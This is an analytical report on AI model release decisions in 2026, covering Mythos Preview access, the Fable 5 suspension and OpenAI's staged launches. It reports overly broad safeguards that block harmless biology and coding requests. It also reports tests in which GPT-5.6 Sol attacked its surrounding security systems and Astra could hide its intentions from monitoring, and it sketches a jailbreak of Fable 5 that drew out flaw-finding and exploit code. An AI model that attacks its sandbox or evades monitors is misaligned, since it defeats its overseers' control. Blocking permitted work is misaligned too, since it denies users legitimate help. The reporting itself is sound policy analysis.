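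In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and OpenAI set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Also in October, Altman announced that OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health risks and could make ChatGPT friendlier again.

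A small group of attached users kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for six more months, during which Altman said publicly that it was harming some people. They succeeded partly because OpenAI could easily do what they asked. It still had the model, and could put it back in a menu and charge for it. Restoring a model that could help someone build a weapon would be far more dangerous, and the same number of protesters might not be enough to bring it back. Naito thinks developers should avoid the conflict by measuring attachment early and making safety changes before it becomes strong. OpenAI missed that opportunity with GPT-4o, which had been the default for more than a year before the company tried to remove it.

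## Claude Mythos Preview and the institutions left outside its restricted release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public because it was good at finding flaws in software. About 50 organisations got access at first. European finance ministers and central bankers soon asked Anthropic to give more organisations access, saying that Europe's banks needed the model to defend themselves. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

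### What Anthropic withheld and who got it

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model whose ability to read and write code made it very good at finding mistakes in it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The same discovery that lets developers repair a program can help an attacker break in. Anthropic expected models with similar skills to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

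Anthropic began a staged release of Claude Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, to let defenders repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. It named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

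This choice of partners made sense for shared software, because a bank in Madrid also becomes safer when Microsoft repairs Windows. But banks also compete with one another, and JPMorgan was the only bank on the public list, which included no European banks. *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain, 2026) reported that Bank of America had also taken part from the start and that other American banks had since gained access.

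Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it said in April that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class "at scale", once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers. It said it would test new safeguards on a less capable model first.

### What European officials asked for

In a speech in Rome on 21 April, Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, wanted the authorities to prevent misuse of the model but said that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). His worry about competition resembles the fear of falling behind in the experiments with parents. A bank that can find its own flaws cheaply has an advantage over one that can't, even if nobody attacks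 either.

On the day of Nagel's speech, Azhar and colleagues reported that Anthropic already planned to admit European banks within days or weeks, after security checks, so the speech cannot have given the company the idea.

The Eurogroup, made up of the euro area's finance ministers, discussed Mythos in Brussels on 4 May. Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's economy minister, said that Europe had to make sure its companies had access to such models and could protect themselves. He suggested using legislation such as the AI Act to help secure access. Bloomberg's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026) attributed the ministers' demand to fear of attack and fear that European companies would fall behind American ones. Officials also complained that they were judging the danger from rumours.

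Bloomberg's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws* (2026) reports that Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, wanted European companies to be able to have their systems tested for the flaws that Mythos could find. This was a narrower request than access to the model, because a company could benefit from such a test without using Mythos itself.

The European Commission also wanted access for public bodies. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it would make sure of getting access, if needed, once the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August. LaCasse also writes that Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice. A regulator's right to examine a model would not let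 banks use it, so carrying out Regnier's threat could have satisfied the Commission without resolving Nagel's complaint.

On 22 May Cuerpo said there had been "limited progress". He also argued that the United States had an interest in Europe's defences, because trouble at a European bank could spread to American ones (Basteiro, 2026, *Spain says EU talks with Anthropic over Mythos concerns are stalled*).

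### When a defender needs the model itself

The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* sets out the case for wider access, which is that hostile groups will sooner or later get a model that finds flaws quickly, and defenders without one will be unable to keep up. By this reasoning, Anthropic's restriction would harm the people it was supposed to protect.

If attackers outside Glasswing could not use a model like Mythos, an excluded bank would be in roughly the same danger as before. But Anthropic could not guarantee this for long. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that a small group of unauthorised users got into Mythos on the day of the announcement. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so an excluded bank mainly loses time to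 prepare.

It loses less if Anthropic and its partners share what the model finds, but how much less depends on where the flaws are:

| Where the flaw is | Would shared findings protect an excluded bank? |
|---|---|
| Software that many organisations use, such as Linux | Yes, once its makers issue a repair and the bank installs it |
| Software the bank wrote for itself | No, unless someone with the model examines it |
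| The way the bank has set up its systems | Only if the shared advice covers the same mistake |

Sharing therefore answers the defender's argument about common software, but not about banks' private systems. Banks have many of these, some of them old. Even with common software, a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, so a bank that is slow to install it may temporarily be in more danger.

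The kind of test Dombrovskis wanted could cover much of what remains. Somebody with access to Mythos would examine a bank's systems and give the bank the results. But the bank would have to let an outsider see its code, and European institutions were uneasy about that. When ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, later negotiated its own access, one issue was how far Anthropic could see into EU systems, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

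Briefings are a weaker substitute for access. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* reported that Anthropic would brief Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, on the threats. A briefing could give supervisors better information than rumours, but it would not find the flaws in a particular bank.

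Access to the model may be of little use to a bank that can't act on the results. By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned in April that immediately giving banks broad access would itself be a risk, because the results could overwhelm the teams that respond to security incidents.

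Excluded companies still had some defences. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament on 6 May that companies were already successfully repairing their systems with weaker models on the market. He expected a few painful years but not a catastrophe. Despina Spanou, a Commission official, urged lawmakers not to neglect basic security measures.

The defender's argument is therefore a good one for giving access to organisations that have important private software and enough staff to repair it, including many large European banks. It is a poor argument for releasing the model to everyone, because attackers would get it too and would need to find only one flaw that a bank had missed.

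### OpenAI's offer and Mistral's opportunity

Anthropic's rivals could offer the Europeans an alternative. In May, George Osborne, a former British chancellor who handles OpenAI's relations with governments, wrote to the European Commission offering access to a new model that could find weaknesses in software. He said OpenAI had also begun contacting member states. According to Payment Expert, OpenAI offered European banks its GPT-5.5 model, which people in the industry regarded as a close substitute for Mythos.

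Turning to OpenAI was a form of what Hirschman called exit, though most of the institutions had never had Mythos to leave. Their ability to go elsewhere put pressure on Anthropic and weakened the protection its restriction gave. But OpenAI reserved unrestricted access to its most capable security models for vetted researchers, governments and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Competition between the two developers enlarged the group of trusted users without opening the models to the public.

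Some Europeans looked to European AI companies. Heise reported that the French bank BNP Paribas expanded its partnership with the Paris developer Mistral while preparing for a new generation of AI models with strong hacking skills. On 9 July the Eurogroup (2026) invited Mistral's chief executive to its discussion of AI and cybersecurity. The group's president, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, said that Europe had to raise the capital and create the conditions for its own AI companies to compete globally.

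By then, demand for one American model had become part of an argument for building European ones. If a European developer built an equivalent, neither Anthropic nor the White House could keep it from European banks. When one developer or country restricts a model, that can encourage others to build their own, although building one takes much longer than signing a contract with OpenAI.

### The White House's objection

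On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give access to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. According to The Next Web, officials feared misuse, and also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency already had access.

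An Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional partners with the government.

American agencies had been seeking access themselves. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks in mid-April, when the Pentagon was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The pressure to adopt the model therefore gave American agencies a reason to overlook the dispute, and then a reason to keep other users from taking up the model's capacity.

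The White House probably slowed European access. On 21 April the banks expected the model within days or weeks. The White House's objection became public eight days later, and by 22 May European ministers were complaining that talks had stalled. But the accounts of the objection relied on anonymous officials, and they described it as concerning the number of organisations, not foreign ones in particular. Payment Expert mentions a fear of spreading such capabilities too widely overseas, but Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had been allowed to try Mythos, so Washington was not blocking all foreign access.

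The White House's objection also can't explain why European banks were left out initially, because Anthropic announced its mostly American list of partners three weeks before the objection became public.

### Wider access in June

On 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The next day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, twice as many as the White House had opposed adding in April. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

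Anthropic did not name the new partners, so it is unclear from the announcement how many were European banks. The company said the expansion followed weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the American government, and that conversations with governments had influenced it.

European demand probably affected which institutions got access. Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to negotiate only days before the offer to ENISA became known. But Anthropic had said in April that it wanted the project to grow, and it was planning to admit European banks before ministers discussed the matter. Outside pressure therefore explains ENISA's place better than it explains the expansion as a whole.

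Even the EU, which has the power to regulate Anthropic, needed five months of pressure to get the company's model for one agency, ENISA. The terms of access were still under negotiation in June, and the American government then forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models. The Commission did not confirm until September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Newman (2026) notes in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that the agency had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber by then.

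In October, Anthropic replaced its invitation-based project with three levels of access that qualified security teams can apply for. An excluded bank can now apply itself and no longer needs a finance minister to request access on its behalf.

### The public launch of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5 had more safeguards, and anyone could buy it.

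Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When they detect one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would also catch some harmless requests.

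Fable 5 therefore did not give excluded banks what they had asked for. If a bank's security team asked it to look for flaws in the bank's software, Opus 4.8 would probably answer instead. Only vetted users could use the model's most powerful security skills, although its other skills were now public.

Anthropic expected demand from ordinary customers to be "very high". It planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough computing capacity. The White House's worry about capacity therefore had some basis, although serving the general public takes far more computing power than serving 120 organisations.

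### Whether the April warning was marketing

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 in 2019, and the history of Mythos gives sceptics similar grounds to suspect Anthropic. Anthropic put a model of the same class on sale nine weeks after its warning, at twice the price of Opus 4.8. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the launch came just over a week after the company filed confidentially to go public. By 1 June, Reuters (2026) was reporting that some experts' early fears that Mythos would enable attacks "now seem overstated".

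But the flaws were real. The Next Web reported that Mozilla repaired 271 of them in Firefox after a single evaluation with the model. The White House, which had no obvious reason to help Anthropic's marketing, opposed wider access because it thought the model was too risky. If attackers did less damage than some experts expected, one reason may be that Glasswing's partners repaired flaws before attackers could use them.

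Anthropic also did not choose when the public first heard of the danger. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a draft blog post with a similar warning became public by accident in March, and that shares in several security companies fell by 5 to 11 percent. The leak is weak evidence that the warning was sincere, since Anthropic had presumably written the draft for publication. But a warning can be both sincere and good for sales, and Anthropic's commercial interest does not settle how dangerous the model was.

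### Why Anthropic launched in June

Anthropic says it released Fable 5 because its safeguards had improved. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, told Nolan that the company felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, which lets a user get round all of a model's safeguards, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. However, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

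The company's statements in the weeks before the launch are hard to reconcile with a steady improvement:

- On 28 May, in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8*, it reported "swift progress" on safeguards and expected to bring models of this class to all customers in the coming weeks.
- On 2 June it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the highly robust safeguards that general release would need.
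- On 9 June it said that its safeguards were robust enough.

Anthropic may have finished the work in that last week, or written the 2 June statement earlier. But the statement also described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, and the safeguards Anthropic launched were not precise. They sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, and Anthropic wrote that it had wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". The company may therefore also have become willing to accept more inconvenience to users in order to launch sooner.

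Anthropic's commercial plans explain its hurry to launch better than the safeguards do. It had wanted to sell models of this class since at least April, and it expected rivals to catch up within a year, so each month of delay reduced its lead. Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) linked the launch to the company's race with OpenAI to go public. But Anthropic already had these motives when it held the model back, so they cannot by themselves explain why it waited nine weeks or launched with safeguards that would annoy some paying customers.

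The most likely account combines the two. Anthropic always intended to sell a model like Fable 5, waited until it had safeguards it considered strong enough, and accepted that they were clumsy because it did not want to wait longer. Customer demand mattered because it made the launch profitable, whether or not anyone complained about the delay.

Pressure from European governments and central banks explains much less of the launch. The ministers wanted the model's security skills, which Fable 5 withheld. If their pressure had driven the launch, Anthropic would have had reason to make those skills more widely available.

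## The suspension of Fable 5 and the limited launches of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on public sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let foreign nationals use it or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off all its customers the same day, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Anthropic had not chosen this delay and could not end it when customers complained, because only the government could do so.

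OpenAI also launched its next two models gradually. At the government's request, it first gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. In September, it let selected organisations use GPT-6 Astra before most paying subscribers.

### The order of 12 June

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon told the administration, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

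Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then wrote to Amodei that Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Anthropic would face civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

American export law counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Axios reports that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go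 offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

A future order might affect fewer people. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A developer with such controls could cut off only foreign users, and American customers would have less reason to object.

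### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic thought the evidence was far too slight for a recall. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given only a verbal description of a jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear and fair rules.

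Anthropic's later tests supported its main point. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, all found the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small model Haiku 4.5.

The company ran these tests itself and wanted its product available again. But two days after the order took effect, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives also asked the administration to lift it. They argued that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). Axios reports that experts also told the administration that other leading models had the same weakness.

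Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, because a letter to a single company does not require their approval.

### The terms on which the models came back

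The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the commitments that Lutnick cited in his second letter. Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them before others raised them
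- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. An American official told Axios that the company's first changes had not satisfied the National Security Agency or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The official said agency heads gradually approved the later changes.

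Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were that strong, the government had less reason to take the model away from everyone. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. The order may therefore have been partly meant to make the company cooperate.

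### Complaints and contingency plans

Users of Fable 5 lost less than users of GPT-4o had. They'd had only three days to build work around the model, and Anthropic's older models remained available. Some were angry anyway, and Willison (2026) introduced Anthropic's statement with "Well this is nuts".

More complaints followed Fable 5's return. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users found basic biology questions blocked and coding tasks more restricted. They also objected that subscribers would soon have to pay extra to use the model. Anthropic extended subscribers' access by five days, to 12 July, but kept the new security blocks and promised only to make them more precise. It could change its pricing without anyone's approval, but weakening the safeguards might have brought back the export controls.

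Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) described businesses scrambling for alternatives to Anthropic. The website Cor Summit reported that some were considering splitting work among several developers' models, with Kimi K2.7 running on their own computers as a fallback. These reports describe plans, and nobody seems to have published a count of customers who switched.

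Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, thought that European firms had no ready alternative to American models. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) also cites research by the cloud company CUDO Compute, in which 46 percent of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market. But 43 percent of respondents still put cost and performance ahead of such concerns, and Warner said most executives he spoke to would still do the same. Companies may therefore keep buying from the same supplier even if a shutdown alarms them.

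### Calls for national AI systems

Foreign politicians worried more about the dependence the shutdown had revealed than about getting the product back. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected their responses. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

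This campaign began before the shutdown, which gave its supporters a vivid example to cite. On 3 June, the European Commission had already published a package of measures on technological independence, including a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission estimated that chips, data centres, software and AI would need a total of €422 billion in investment over a decade, but did not confirm where the money would come from.

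It also gave some of them an argument against caution. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, responded to the American restriction, imposed in the name of security, by criticising Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. If governments respond by paying for their own frontier models, a later pause will need the agreement of more developers.

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, questioned whether Europe should join the AI race. She doubted that closing the gap was worth the cost if European models would be only a few percentage points worse, and suggested smaller, more efficient models instead. She also thought that the fear of being left behind benefits the companies that build AI.

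### Whether the pressure moved Washington

The administration had reasons to listen. President Trump had made AI exports a priority, and an industry source warned in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if Washington could disable it. A news summary by Mr Bagel reports that Amazon and other companies warned of the consequences of the shutdown during the negotiations, although Amazon's complaint had led to the shutdown.

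Members of Congress from both parties also wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their questions, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), included who could restore access, by what criteria, and whether open-weight models had the same capability. They asked for answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. The timing suggests that the letter may have influenced him, but the members had asked him to explain the order, not to lift it.

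The order in which people regained access suggests that foreign demand had little influence:

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Mythos 5 partly restored | More than 100 American companies and agencies |
| 1 July | Fable 5 restored | Customers worldwide |
| By September | Mythos 5 extended to ENISA | The EU's cybersecurity agency |

European officials had campaigned for access to Mythos since April, but their agency waited months longer for it than the American organisations did. When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5, it was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

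The best-documented reason Fable 5 returned is that Anthropic met the government's demands. The agencies required further fixes, which would have been unnecessary if they only wanted an excuse to end an unpopular order. Italy's block on ChatGPT likewise lasted until OpenAI complied. Pressure from companies and Congress may have made officials work faster, and one of Axios' sources thought Washington had mobilised an unusual number of agencies for one technical problem. But officials could equally have moved fast because they took the danger seriously.

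Customers could press Anthropic, which was preparing to go public and needed its product to be reliably available. Bove suggests that these plans gave the company a reason to appease the administration. Since Anthropic could not end the delay itself, the prospect of losing customers was a reason to accept the government's terms.

### GPT-5.6 and the June framework

On 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the models early.

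The framework did not yet exist when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models, on 26 June. OpenAI had shown the government its plans, and officials asked it to begin with a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company agreed and shared the partners' names with the government. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners. Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to Park in *The Federal Gate*.

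OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. But it called the limited preview the best route to a wider release within weeks. That was a reasonable view, since Fable 5 was still offline and Lutnick had just shown what he could do to a company that resisted. OpenAI released the models widely in July.

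Kessler later made the threat explicit when he was asked what would happen if a developer did not come forward voluntarily. He told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. A developer can refuse to take part in the framework, but it would risk an order like the one against Anthropic.

OpenAI agreed to a request to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a preview, though it did not believe in the approach. Its own tests had found that the flagship model, Sol, did not reach the highest danger level for cybersecurity in its safety policy, though it said that such tests could not cover every possible use. Demand for the models was strong enough for OpenAI to want a quick public launch, but it still complied with the request.

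### Astra's two delays

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. Under its policy, a model has critical capabilities if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

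By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports what OpenAI achieved in the meantime. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models very hard or impossible hacking exercises and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

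OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged one worse result, that Astra could hide its intentions from monitoring software more easily than Sol could, at least when testers told it to try. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously, but launched the model on 3 September anyway. The four-week delay was long enough to strengthen the defences against hacking but not to solve the monitoring problem. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models the week of the launch. OpenAI may have judged the remaining risk acceptable, or it may not have wanted to fall behind its rivals, but the public record does not show which.

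The next wait, for GPT-6 Astra, was much shorter but annoyed people more. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. It promised that Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers and software developers would get access over the following days. 9to5Mac noted that the launch resembled that of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI gave a safety reason for part of this arrangement. It had said on 1 September that Astra's most advanced cybersecurity skills would go first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders. That explains why subscribers could not get those skills, but neither that statement nor the safety overview published on launch day explains why they had to wait for a version without them.

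Within a day, Altman had apologised for a "messy rollout", according to ZURB. ZURB also quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex coding tool, offering "one banked reset for every day you don't have access". A banked reset lets subscribers restore their usage allowance when they need it. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026) reports that Altman promised a broad release "in the near future", starting with Pro subscribers, but named no date. Users later reported in *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that they had access to the model.

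OpenAI had promised the wider release at launch, so complaints cannot have caused it, though they may have brought it forward. They more clearly led to the apology, and perhaps to the compensation. Compensating customers for each day they wait could make a longer safety delay easier for them to accept. It also makes each day more expensive for the developer, which gives it a small incentive to finish quickly.

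### Whether early access is unfair

One user in *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* was jealous of people who had early access and were filling Twitter with their projects, and wished there were at least a lottery. Another replied that it might help to have 100,000 followers. A more serious complaint is that a developer or government that picks who gets a powerful model first also picks who can use it to win customers, write software faster or publish a discovery. Joachim Nagel of the Bundesbank made this point about banks and Mythos, and Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, told Axios that the order against Anthropic had a flavour of "picking winners and losers". The secrecy around GPT-5.6 made suspicion easier, since outsiders could not check whether its 20 partners were defenders of important networks or just good customers.

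The usual reply is that a firm loses little by waiting a few weeks for a new model. If the model makes programmers 5 percent more productive than the old one did, a competitor that gets it four weeks earlier gains 5 percent of 20 working days. That is one extra day of work per programmer, which is rarely enough to decide which firm succeeds in a market.

But the same firms may get early access every time. If they get a four-week lead on each of four models a year, they have the better model for 16 weeks out of 52. Their average gain would still be small, about four days' work a year, but some rewards, such as a patent or a payment for finding a software flaw, go entirely to whoever finishes first. Early users also learn how to work with the new model before others have it. A developer can reduce these advantages by choosing partners for their role in defence, publishing their names and limiting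 what they may do with the model before its general release.

Defenders of a delay would add that even a substantial cost may be small beside the harm it prevents. In a simple form, a delay is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *w* × *V*

where *H* is the damage from a disaster, *p* is the amount by which the delay lowers its probability, *w* is the number of weeks and *V* is what users lose each week. With invented figures, a three-week delay that costs users $200 million a week costs $600 million in all. If it might prevent a $50 billion cyberattack, it is worth the cost as long as it lowers the chance of that attack by more than 1.2 percentage points.

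The argument depends mainly on the size of *p*, the amount by which a delay reduces the chance that somebody will misuse a powerful model. It is easy to overstate *p* by confusing it with the whole chance of misuse. Astra's safeguards improved measurably during the four weeks spent on them, so *p* was probably above zero. If Anthropic's tests were right, suspending Fable 5 over the Amazon technique removed almost none of the risk, because the same help was available from GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. The security experts who opposed the order went further, arguing that defenders lose more than attackers do. If so, *p* is negative and even a delay with no other drawbacks is a mistake.

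### How open-weight models limit a delay

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an afternoon, but nobody could have withdrawn Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model. Restricting a closed model can therefore keep a capability scarce for longer when open-weight models are further behind.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The gap may be wider in cybersecurity, the area that matters most for these cases. The research group Epoch AI put the lag there at more than half a year in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October.

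The delays of 2026 were shorter than either estimate. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days and OpenAI held Astra back for about four weeks, so a delay could still give developers time for safeguards, or allow the kind of repairs that Project Glasswing's partners made. But if a developer withheld a model for a year, an open-weight equivalent would probably appear first.

Neither estimate gives a fixed time until open-weight developers catch up. Both compare publicly available models, so they do not show how far open-weight developers are behind laboratories' unreleased models. Some developers also learn from the answers of released models, which is one reason Fable 5's classifiers check for attempts to copy its abilities. Delaying a model's public release also keeps it from these developers, which could slow them down.

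The average gap also poorly predicts the gap on any single dangerous capability. Kimi K2.7 was weaker than Fable 5 overall but could match it on the flaws in Amazon's report. To judge whether a restriction will work, a government has to ask whether an open-weight model can already do the particular thing it fears, as the members of Congress asked Lutnick.

An open-weight model protects customers against another shutdown. A European company that runs one on its own machines needs no licence from the US government and does not have to trust Anthropic's or OpenAI's promises. But it gives up some quality. The best open-weight model is also Chinese, and Raschka put the best American one about six months behind the leading closed models. Companies that care about performance may therefore keep an open-weight model in reserve and keep using the closed model for as long as they can get it.

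## How lost skills could make AI adoption hard to reverse

A company that loses one AI model can usually switch to another. Giving up AI would be much harder if its staff could no longer do the work themselves. Lambiotte, of Oxford's Mathematical Institute, built a mathematical model of this problem in November 2026. In the model, a population can go on relying on AI even though everyone did better work before they had it. Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so it illustrates how people could get stuck relying on AI but can't predict how often they will.

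### How the model works

Everyone in the model does the same task, either with AI or without it. Unaided work is worth the person's own skill, *s*, which runs from 0 for someone with no skill to 1 for a full expert. Work done with AI is worth *b*, however skilled the person is. Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI, at a speed set by *λ*:

| | Value of the work | Change in skill over time |
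|---|---|---|
| Without AI | *s* | d*s*/d*t* = *λ*(1 − *s*) |
| With AI | *b* | d*s*/d*t* = −*λs* |

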